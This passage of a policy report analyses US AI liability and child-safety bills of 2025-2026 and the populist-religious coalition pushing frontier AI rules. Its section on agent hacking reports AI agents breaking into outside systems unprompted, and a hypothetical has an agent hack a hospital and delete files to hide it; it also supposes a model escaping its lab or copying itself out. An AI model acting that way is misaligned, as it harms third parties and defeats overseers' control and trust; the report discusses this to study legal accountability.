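The bill also defines harm broadly. It covers death, injury and property damage, as well as financial loss, damage to reputation, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Product liability law seldom compensates purely financial losses, so including them would expand liability considerably. The language on distorted behavior resembles Hawley's 2023 complaint that AI could manipulate people.

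**Claims against developers.** Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, and breaking a specific promise about the product. If the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used it or misused it in a foreseeable way, the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had "exercised all possible care". The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which are flaws in a single unit. The omission matters little for software, since copies are normally identical.

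In a design case, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. This is difficult to prove about a system whose workings are secret, but the claimant would not have to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one.

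The most important part of the bill for AI safety may be its definition of design, which includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer could not avoid liability by saying that it never designed its model to deceive people. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk, because the design test covers only foreseeable risks. The bill links the requirement of an alternative design to the negligence claim, but developers would surely argue that it also applies to strict liability claims about design.

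A product that violated a safety statute would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. Complying with the statute would help a developer in court but would not guarantee a win.

**Claims against deployers.** A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, such as a hospital with a diagnostic program or a student with a chatbot. Deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The main exception applies when the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. The deployer could then owe everything the developer would have owed, but could try to recover the money from the developer later.

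**Who may sue.** The bill would let individuals, their legal representatives and classes of individuals sue in federal court. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. The list omits companies, although the section on developers is headed "harm to business or consumer", so a business that lost money might have to rely on state law. Claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the period would begin at 18.

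Developers could not use contracts with deployers to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The same ban would apply to the terms of service for ordinary users. It would probably void clauses that force customers into private arbitration, although companies would defend those clauses under federal arbitration law.

**Foreign developers.** Before offering a product in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint a U.S. resident as its agent to receive legal papers. If it did not, the attorney general could ask a court to keep the product off the market. Having an agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit but does not ensure that a company in Beijing pays a judgment. Making deployers liable in place of absent developers may have more effect, because it gives American businesses a financial reason to avoid foreign models whose makers they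 could not recover money from.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could pass stronger protections. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the result as a safety net of minimal protection. This fits Hawley's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn's draft would allow similar claims against developers but preempt state AI rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

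The Senate referred S. 2937 to the Judiciary Committee, where both sponsors sit, so the bill did not have to go through Cruz's Commerce Committee. It has not advanced since, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists its status as introduced.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, at a press conference with parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves. The bill would ban AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) for anyone under 18. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

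Companies would also have to verify users' ages. They would face criminal penalties for letting chatbots draw children into sexual conversations or encourage them to harm themselves or others (Roll Call, 2025). A ban backed by criminal law differs from a right to sue because a prosecutor, rather than the family, decides whether to bring a case. But the government can enforce an age limit before anyone is injured.

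The bill attracted a wider group of senators than Hawley's other AI bills. Its first supporters were Blumenthal, the Alabama Republican Katie Britt, and the Democrats Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. According to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, later supporters included the China hawk Tom Cotton, Mike Lee of Utah, and the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch. Republicans seem less concerned about rivalry with China when the regulated product is an AI companion for teenagers, so their support for this bill is little indication of how they would vote on frontier AI.

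Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, opposed this kind of law in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). She argued that age verification and blanket bans had been ineffective for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She preferred parental controls and narrower safeguards. Her objection is strongest against age checks, which require adults to identify themselves too.

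Bills on children's safety have come closer to enactment than other AI bills, but the two chambers disagree about what to pass. In August 2026, a Senate committee approved four proposals on online harm to children, including harm from chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". That dispute could block a chatbot law even if most senators supported the GUARD Act.

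### The bill on personal data and copyrighted works

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, S. 2367, on July 21, 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. Axios (2025) noted that the White House was about to release an AI plan focused on winning the race with other countries and unlikely to address copyright.

Under the bill, individuals could sue anyone who took, sold, used or exploited their personal data or copyrighted works without clear consent. Townhall (2025) reported that a company asking for consent would have to name every third party that would get access to the data. Hawley called the industry's training practices "the largest intellectual property theft in American history".

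This bill would give a novelist a clear claim against a company that trained a model on her books without permission. She would not have to show that the model was dangerous, and the company could defend itself by showing that she had consented. The bill might slow the training of large models by making data more expensive, but a developer that paid for all its data could still build a model capable of helping with a biological attack. The bill belongs with AI safety legislation mainly because it has the same sponsors and opponents.

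The latest action WTFVote lists for the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Hacking by AI agents and the problem of intent

In the summer and fall of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside computer systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, fit these cases poorly because it punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Even its provision on reckless damage requires an intentional entry. When an agent breaks in while pursuing some other task, no human has chosen to break in. The engineers may have known that this could happen without intending it.

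Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee on September 30 that the legal standard of intent was written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil's warning is most convincing for criminal law. Ohm thought state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair practices could already support some civil cases.

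Hawley and Murphy responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would base liability on people's own decisions. According to Roll Call, the plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. The plan would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

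*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, gives the fullest account of the bill's terms. An operator would face civil and criminal liability for running an agent knowing it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

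"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than recklessness. It is reasonable for making a company pay damages, but many people who support the bill would hesitate to imprison an engineer for an oversight. One advantage of the standard is that a company can't protect itself by not testing its agents for hacking ability, as it could if only actual knowledge counted. The sponsors could keep this advantage by requiring only negligence for damages but recklessness for prison.

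The bill was at a very early stage in October 2026. According to Hawley's October 1 release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators had "announced" it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had yet to do so.

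*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on October 7 that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, had a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties (people with no connection to the developer) to sue when an AI agent harms them. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This is a much larger change than the Hawley–Murphy bill, which would protect developers that had adequate safeguards.

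### A hospital attack under each bill

Suppose a debt collector licenses an AI agent and tells it to find patients with unpaid bills. Nobody tells it to hack. The agent finds a stolen password, enters a hospital's network and deletes files to hide what it did, which shuts down the emergency room's computers for a day. A patient dies because her doctors cannot see that she is allergic to a drug. The hospital loses $4 million.

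Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient's family could sue the agent's developer in federal court. They might argue that a safer version would have used only the passwords its operator gave it. The agent's surprising behavior would count as part of its design. The developer could reply that no reasonable alternative existed, that the doctors' own mistake caused the death, or that the risk was unforeseeable, though this last claim would be hard to believe after the incidents of 2026.

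The court would normally dismiss the debt collector from the suit, because it neither changed the agent nor misused it on purpose. But if the developer were bankrupt, the debt collector could owe the family the full amount. The hospital is a company, so it appears to have no claim under the bill for its $4 million. It could sue under state law, where it is still uncertain whether an agent is a product.

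The Hawley–Murphy bill would let federal and state prosecutors bring a case against the developer. They would have to prove that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that the agent could hack. The developer's best defense would be evidence of serious testing, monitoring and limits on the agent's access. The debt collector would probably not be liable unless it had seen warnings, such as an earlier break-in, and kept the agent running.

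Whether the hospital could sue under Hawley and Murphy's bill depends on the final wording. The hacking law already lets victims sue in some circumstances, but it excludes suits over negligently designed software. Congress would need to change that exclusion for the hospital to recover money from a careless developer. According to LaCasse, Ohm recommended an express right for victims to sue developers and deployers, and strict liability when a cyberattack by an agent causes serious injury or death.

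Under the CLAIM Act, the family would not have to show that the developer was careless, and evidence of good testing would not defeat their claim. They would still have to connect the agent to the death. The data bill would help only if someone exploited the patients' records without the patients' consent, and even then it would provide no remedy for the death. The GUARD Act would not apply, because the agent was not a companion for a child.

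If the agent escapes from the developer's own laboratory before the company has sold it to anyone, the family might instead lose for that reason alone. Both the strict liability rule and the design test in the AI LEAD Act concern the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and the developer could argue that neither had occurred. The Hawley–Murphy bill suits this case better, since a duty to keep an agent from hacking need not depend on a sale.

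### How far liability reaches catastrophic risk

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If courts valued each death at $10 million, the claims would total $10 trillion, and the expected damage from the release would be $10 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would have a financial reason to spend up to $500 million on removing the risk, which is one-twentieth of what the expected damage would justify.

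Congress could narrow the difference by requiring developers to carry insurance, or by allowing extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. The AI LEAD Act does neither. In a separate summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, like that for other "ultra-hazardous" activities. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the company holds all the evidence. Strict liability would solve that problem, but a bankrupt company still could not pay.

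Some dangerous events leave no victim who could sue. If a model copied itself onto outside computers and did nothing else for a month, that might be an unusually clear warning, but no one could show an injury. State attorneys general could help when a system costs millions of people a few dollars each. They would have more trouble with a gradual loss of trust in elections or a fall in wages, because each has many causes.

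In other cases, such as an epidemic started by an attacker, the victims would be obvious, but investigators might never learn which model, if any, had helped him, especially if he ran a downloaded one on his own machine. A developer would also blame the attacker. The AI LEAD Act partly answers that defense by covering products that are dangerous when misused in foreseeable ways, but a jury would still have to decide how much of the harm to blame on the software.

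Supporters of liability mainly want to influence what companies do before an accident. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin said that "opening the courtroom" would force developers to build their products with safety in mind. Liability works well for frequent, moderately expensive harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, because executives and insurers can learn from one case what the next will cost. It works poorly for a disaster that has never happened, because executives who think a catastrophe is nearly impossible won't pay much to prevent it. If the disaster ended civilization, no court would be left to hold them liable.

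The AI LEAD Act would let courts issue injunctions, but only for violations, and a developer violates the main liability section by causing harm. The bill therefore gives nobody a way to block a dangerous release in advance. The testing bill has the same weakness.

Liability would be more useful if Congress passed both bills. A developer that had received a federal warning about its model would have difficulty convincing a jury that the danger was unforeseeable. If a developer released a model without joining the testing program, it would violate a safety statute, which would arguably make its product defective under the AI LEAD Act. Together, the bills would give companies a financial reason to act on test results, which the government could not force them to do.

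### Objections and replies

Defense lawyers object that the AI LEAD Act is premature. The bill's findings state that several teenagers died "after being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot", although the Drug and Device Law Blog pointed out that no court had yet decided who was liable. Congress can legislate before courts reach verdicts, but the blog is right that the finding treats a disputed question as settled.

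A more serious objection is that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier, which, according to Barnes & Thornburg, raises concerns about due process and fairness. The provision would help families who have already lost a child, but it can't be justified as deterrence because it can't make a past product safer. If the sponsors needed a concession to win over a Republican, they could drop this provision without weakening the bill much.

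Product law also treats a design as fixed, but the UIC Law Library notes that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data. Under the AI LEAD Act, a company could argue that its model was safe when first sold. Claimants would answer that every update is a new distribution, and they would often be right, since companies usually change their models by releasing new versions. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the Act on whether updates count as new distributions.

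Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and shared the industry's worry about a patchwork of state rules. The AI LEAD Act would not prevent a patchwork, because it does not preempt stricter state laws. Its sponsors can fairly reply that companies already sell cars and medicines under the product liability laws of 50 states.

Because the bill has no threshold, it would also expose small companies to the same claims as Google, but its ban on waivers would protect many of them. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that can't test or repair the underlying model. The bill might well help a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, but it would probably hurt one that trains its own.

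## Populist media, religious conservatives and AI safety groups, 2025–2026

Conservative broadcasters and pastors opposed AI on broader grounds than Hawley did in his bills. They objected to building something greater than a human being, to job losses, to the power of a few rich men, and to the harm chatbots did to children. Groups that worry about human extinction began recruiting these critics in 2025. By May 2026 Steve Bannon was asking Trump, rather than Congress, to require government approval of the most capable models before release, a stricter rule than the testing program Hawley had proposed.

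### Bannon and Allen on *War Room*

Joe Allen discussed AI on Bannon's program for about five years. He focused on transhumanism, which he defines in The Blaze's *The cyborg future is coming* as the attempt to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Bannon wrote the foreword to his book on the subject, *Dark Aeon*. Allen, who describes himself as a heterodox Christian, told Transformer that AI was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. He believed the developers wanted to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God". He thought even a committed atheist should find this disturbing.

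Bannon has used similar language, comparing Elon Musk and other technology billionaires to the four horsemen of the apocalypse. In Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025), Allen doubted that Bannon meant this literally, but thought Bannon was much more literal in calling transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

Bannon also has more worldly complaints. By May 2026 he had been warning his audience about job losses for more than a year, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). In January 2026 he said on another podcast that the companies had introduced AI without clarity, transparency or accountability. He believed this explained the "building anger of working-class people", according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026).

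The broadcaster Glenn Beck has signed on to two of the campaigns described below. Bannon has done more than Beck or Tucker Carlson to turn the populists' complaints into demands for specific rules.

### Hawley's speech to the National Conservatism Conference

On September 4, 2025, Hawley put the religious argument in political terms at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist right in Washington. Speakers at earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Hawley mentioned censorship only in passing. Later that day, Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Trump at an event down the street, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

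Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it to a serpent, and said Silicon Valley's leaders were on the same quest. He took the word "transhumanism" from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". For Hawley, "a few of us" revealed the movement's aim. It wanted to overcome ordinary limits and ordinary lives, so it had no place for a farmer or a construction worker.

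The rest of his case was about liberty. He described the past twenty years of consumer technology as a transfer of power "from us to them" and expected AI to continue it. He said self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", and that genetically modified people might eventually rule over everyone else.

James Pethokoukis, a writer who favors faster technological progress, objected in *Luddite's Lament* (Faster, Please!) that Hawley had turned the AI boom into a transhumanist plot. That is a fair criticism of the first half of the speech. A freight company buys self-driving trucks to save on wages, and its managers may know nothing about transhumanism. Hawley partly anticipated this objection when he said AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". But if motives don't matter, he could have made his argument about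 jobs and power without bringing in Huxley or Gilgamesh.

More concretely, he wanted the law to allow only humans to drive, make contracts and advise on critical medical treatment. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. Americans would own their data and could sue companies that used it, and Congress would repeal Section 230 completely. He also asked for technical standards to protect children, and for Congress to leave state AI laws alone.

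Hawley devoted one sentence to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. He said the government should inspect all such systems so that the public could "better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He followed through 25 days later, when he and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. His stated aim was to get information, which may help explain why the bill lets a developer release a model whatever the tests find.

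### The June 2026 essay

In June 2026, Hawley spoke about AI at a black-tie dinner held by American Compass, a think tank with close ties to Vice President Vance. He told about 500 guests that AI would test the nation's founding covenant. A few days later, he made a less apocalyptic case in The Free Press. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) wrote that AI was neither a blessing nor a curse and that its effects would depend on who made the decisions.

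Hawley's example was Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000 people. The city council approved a $6 billion data center after hours of objections from residents, and a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent who was up for reelection. Hawley wanted binding rules requiring such projects to supply their own power and protect local water. On jobs, he rejected a universal basic income because he thinks paying people not to work takes away their sense of purpose. He asked the government to study the labor market and help workers adapt, a much milder proposal than his 2025 idea of banning driverless trucks.

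The essay's third subject was safety, by which Hawley meant the safety of children. He wrote that "the most dangerous frontier" of AI was "your child's bedroom". He described the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents are suing OpenAI. He urged the Senate to pass the GUARD Act, his bill to keep AI companions away from minors. The Judiciary Committee had approved it 22–0 in April 2026, but Hawley said technology companies were pressing the Senate not to hold a floor vote.

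His essay was for a general audience, and its few hundred words on safety were all about teenagers. He did not ask for tests of frontier models, although his office listed the testing bill among his achievements when it republished the essay. He still supported that bill and asked for a vote on it in September.

### Which complaints lead to rules on frontier AI

People who fear that an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might escape its operators' control, have the most direct reason to want it tested before release and to want someone to have the power to stop the release. Few populists start from this fear of catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme worries.

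The religious objection supports a stricter but narrower rule, a ban on superintelligence. Someone who believes that creating a mind greater than the human mind is blasphemy should oppose a superintelligent system even if it passes every safety test. But that belief is a weak reason to care whether today's models can break into a power grid, and a regulator could not use it to decide what to measure.

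Concern about lost work leads to laws other than frontier testing, such as those that reserve some jobs for people, require companies to report layoffs or help workers retrain. A frontier testing law might even hurt a trucker, because a system that had passed federal tests would be easier to sell to his employer. Concern about children's safety leads to age limits and rules on how chatbots talk. Those rules would cover a cheap companion app but not a powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

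Resentment of unaccountable elites can lead populists to support or oppose AI safety rules. It gives them a reason to support inspections, public disclosure and lawsuits, which all take some control away from executives. But inspections require experts, and Hawley wrote in his essay that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". His own testing bill would rely on experts at the Energy Department. A populist can accept that if elected officials keep the final decision, as the bill's reports to Congress are meant to ensure.

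### Pastors and conservative organizations

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that for evangelicals the issue is "man's place in the cosmos". They believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Even so, Christian leaders have asked the government for quite different things.

In May 2025 a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" rather than slowing down. One of them, the pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, was mainly worried that AI would do people's thinking for them. He tells students that AI may outline a sermon but never write the manuscript.

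Other evangelicals went much further that October by signing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Johnnie Moore called smarter-than-human machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and said they were unnecessary because narrower tools could cure diseases. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, warned more cautiously against a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open building such systems under better rules. The best-known Catholic signer was Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the pope on AI.

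Hawley has also tried to win over religious readers. He wrote in the religious journal *First Things* that AI could serve either "liberty or license". Stonestreet and Padgett discussed the essay in *Josh Hawley, AI, and the Public Good*, written for the Colson Center, a Christian education group.

Among the conservative policy groups, the Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and children, came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Michael Toscano, a member of its staff, signed the May 2026 letter asking Trump for mandatory tests and government approval of frontier models, as did Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a conservative campaign committee. The American Principles Project, a socially conservative advocacy group, did address Congress, but to endorse the 2026 version of AICOA, an antitrust bill that does not regulate AI development. A senator could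 therefore please that group by voting for the bill without doing anything about dangerous models.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

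Bannon and Beck signed the open letter calling for a ban on superintelligent AI, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) mentioned the two broadcasters in its first sentence, giving the Future of Life Institute the attention it presumably wanted from including them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

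The wording allowed such a varied group to sign. Bengio could sign because the ban would end once scientists knew how to build superintelligence safely, and a person who thinks superintelligence is blasphemous could sign because that might never happen. They would disagree about the ban only if scientists solved the safety problem.

The statement is much less useful as a guide to legislation. It names no agency, compute threshold or penalty, and gives no way for an inspector to recognize a superintelligence project before it succeeds. The institute's list of signers included seven former members of Congress, from both parties, who could no longer vote on bills. Bannon's signature suggests that opposing superintelligence was acceptable on the populist right, but it was unclear until the following May whether he would back a particular law.

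### Groups built to reach conservatives

The Future of Life Institute next tried to build a coalition from a list of names. In early January 2026, it brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, Trump supporters and people who had drafted Sanders to run for president, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reprints the opening of a Verge article.

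The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 4. According to Dawn, it has 34 principles under five themes, including human control, avoiding concentrated power, and corporate accountability. Bannon, unions and faith groups endorsed it. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing". They do agree on the principles, but they could still disagree on policy. "Accountability for AI companies" could mean lawsuits to Hawley, a licensing agency to a Democrat, and a breakup to an antitrust campaigner.

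The safety groups also adapted their message. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Transformer that concerns fell into "two big buckets", immediate harms and long-term existential threats. She pointed to state laws on children and chatbots as the current wave. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan lobbying group, used moral language that would suit a sermon in his comment on the superintelligence statement, warning of "human hubris" and "power without moral restraint".

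Humans First, which began its public campaign in late February 2026, was the most direct attempt to organize populists. Joe Allen left *War Room* to help start it. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early Tea Party activist who cofounded Women for Trump and helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. The group also has a director for the left, Alexander McCoy. When a Spitfire News reporter attended a town hall in a Manhattan church, all three organizers who spoke had left-wing backgrounds, and Allen sat in a back corner.

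An organizer told the same reporter that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had incubated Humans First, which has since become independent. Conservative opponents could use this connection against Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a fake grassroots movement created to infiltrate the right. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that directs money to causes its followers consider most valuable, including AI safety. The New York Times also found that newcomers to the backlash were meeting established organizations with ties to effective altruism, some funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

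The Dossier was right that safety organizations had helped create Humans First, and the group's website should say so plainly. But the charge of infiltration wrongly implies that the conservatives were duped. Allen had been denouncing AI on *War Room* for years before the group existed, and Kremer had built her own following. The funding is more embarrassing than the ideology, and a campaign against technology oligarchs should explain why a founder of Facebook pays for parts of the movement.

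### The May 2026 letter to Trump

On May 15, 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and more than 50 others. About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that they wanted Trump to impose this by executive order.

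The signers' reasons were close to those of AI safety researchers. They wrote that the most powerful systems could already, or would soon, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, both of which need government permission. They still attacked "unelected elites", but used the attack to argue for a frontier AI rule. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed, and the safety groups' influence on the text seems obvious.

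Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level", and it did go further than Hawley's testing bill. The signers wanted the government to be able to refuse a release, a power the bill does not include. Axios reported that even the administration officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval.

### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The Future of Life Institute organized the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The program included clergy from several denominations, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

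Sanders, who spoke first, said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" rather than progressive or conservative. He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. That month, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced a bill with the same aims.

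Bannon agreed with Sanders about the companies, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But he wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology entirely (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders's proposed pause depends on cooperation with Beijing, so a senator who accepts Bannon's view of China would have trouble voting for it.

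They also disagreed about who should act. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described the event as an effort to persuade Congress to work faster. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." An executive order would avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule, but the next president could revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. It would also have to come from Trump, who had told reporters two days earlier that "whoever wins AI, wins".

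Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had already rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States.

### Whether the alliance is a mistake

Progressive critics worry about who would enforce the laws that the alliance wins. Spitfire News pointed out that any federal law would probably take effect under Trump, and that state enforcement could fall to governors such as Florida's Ron DeSantis. Democrats who voted for these laws would have little say in how Republicans used the new powers. The main example is age checks, which collect adults' identities as well as children's. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan town hall raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance, yet Humans First was supporting a Florida bill that might require it.

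The objection is strong against laws on speech and age verification, where an official can decide whose website to pursue. It is weaker against tests for bioweapons or hacking, which are harder to slant politically. But a hostile administration could still exploit the lack of a testing deadline in Hawley's bill.

Progressives are divided over Hawley. Kuttner (2026), in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)*, describes an August hearing at which the senator attacked companies that use personal data to charge each customer a different price. Most of his witnesses could have come from a Democratic hearing. One of them, Lindsay Owens of the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, called his outrage "authentic" and left worried that Democrats "may be outflanked". That would be a problem for Democratic candidates but could help AI legislation, because two parties competing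 for the same angry voters have a reason to pass something. Other progressives judge him issue by issue. When he opened an investigation of OpenAI that September, Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) included the judgment that it was "only a start".

Voters may also come to associate AI safety with Bannon, which could lead Democrats to avoid it. In 2021 Democrats refused to join Hawley's antitrust bills, even though the bills resembled their own. The safety groups have so far limited this risk by recruiting from both sides, and Bannon's appearance did not deter Warren. A safety movement that worked only with conservatives would face a greater risk.

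One argument for the alliance is that Democrats cannot reach 60 Senate votes alone. Refusing to work with anyone who defended Trump after January 6 would leave almost nobody to ask for the remaining votes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had read Hawley's 2025 speech made a similar case, arguing that the senator might know less about extinction risk than most effective altruists but was at least resisting the industry's lobbyists.

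The vote count justifies working with Republican senators, but it is a weaker defense of sharing a stage with Bannon, who has no vote in Congress and wants to bypass it. His value depends on whether he can influence people who do have votes.

### Evidence that the pressure worked

The best example of Bannon's influence is still Senator Marsha Blackburn, who abandoned her compromise on the state-law moratorium after he campaigned against it. At most, he got her to return to a position she had held a few weeks before. Getting a senator who opposes AI rules to sponsor one would be much harder.

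Later attempts were less successful. In early 2026, Kremer led a Humans First group to the office of Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, to demand a vote on DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. The state senate had passed the bill, which would require children to get a parent's permission to use companion chatbots. Perez still refused to schedule it.

It is also unclear whether the broadcasters or the senators are leading. Hawley endorsed licensing in 2023, long before Bannon asked for government approval of models. Allen told Transformer that people look to politicians "for social proof", and that figures such as Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene make their supporters more suspicious of the companies. On Allen's account, the broadcasters gain credibility from the senators at least as much as they put pressure on them.

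Bannon's main audience may be in the White House. In January 2026, a Daily Signal correspondent told him on *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, and that three of them had united against the investors who wanted to build it faster (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

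## China policy and complaints about "woke AI", 2025–2026

The Republicans whose votes an AI safety bill needs also want to stay ahead of China and keep left-wing bias out of chatbots. Concern about China has had the larger effect on Congress. By early December 2026, it had brought three bills on chip exports close to passage as part of the annual defense bill. The campaign against "woke AI" changed federal purchasing rules and one senator's draft bill, but there is no sign that it has decided a vote in Congress.

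### Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China

Hawley introduced his own China bill, S. 321, on January 29, 2025, eight months before the testing bill. He was responding to R1, a free model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on what DeepSeek described as a fraction of the budget. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, published by his office, quotes him as saying that economic superiority means "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

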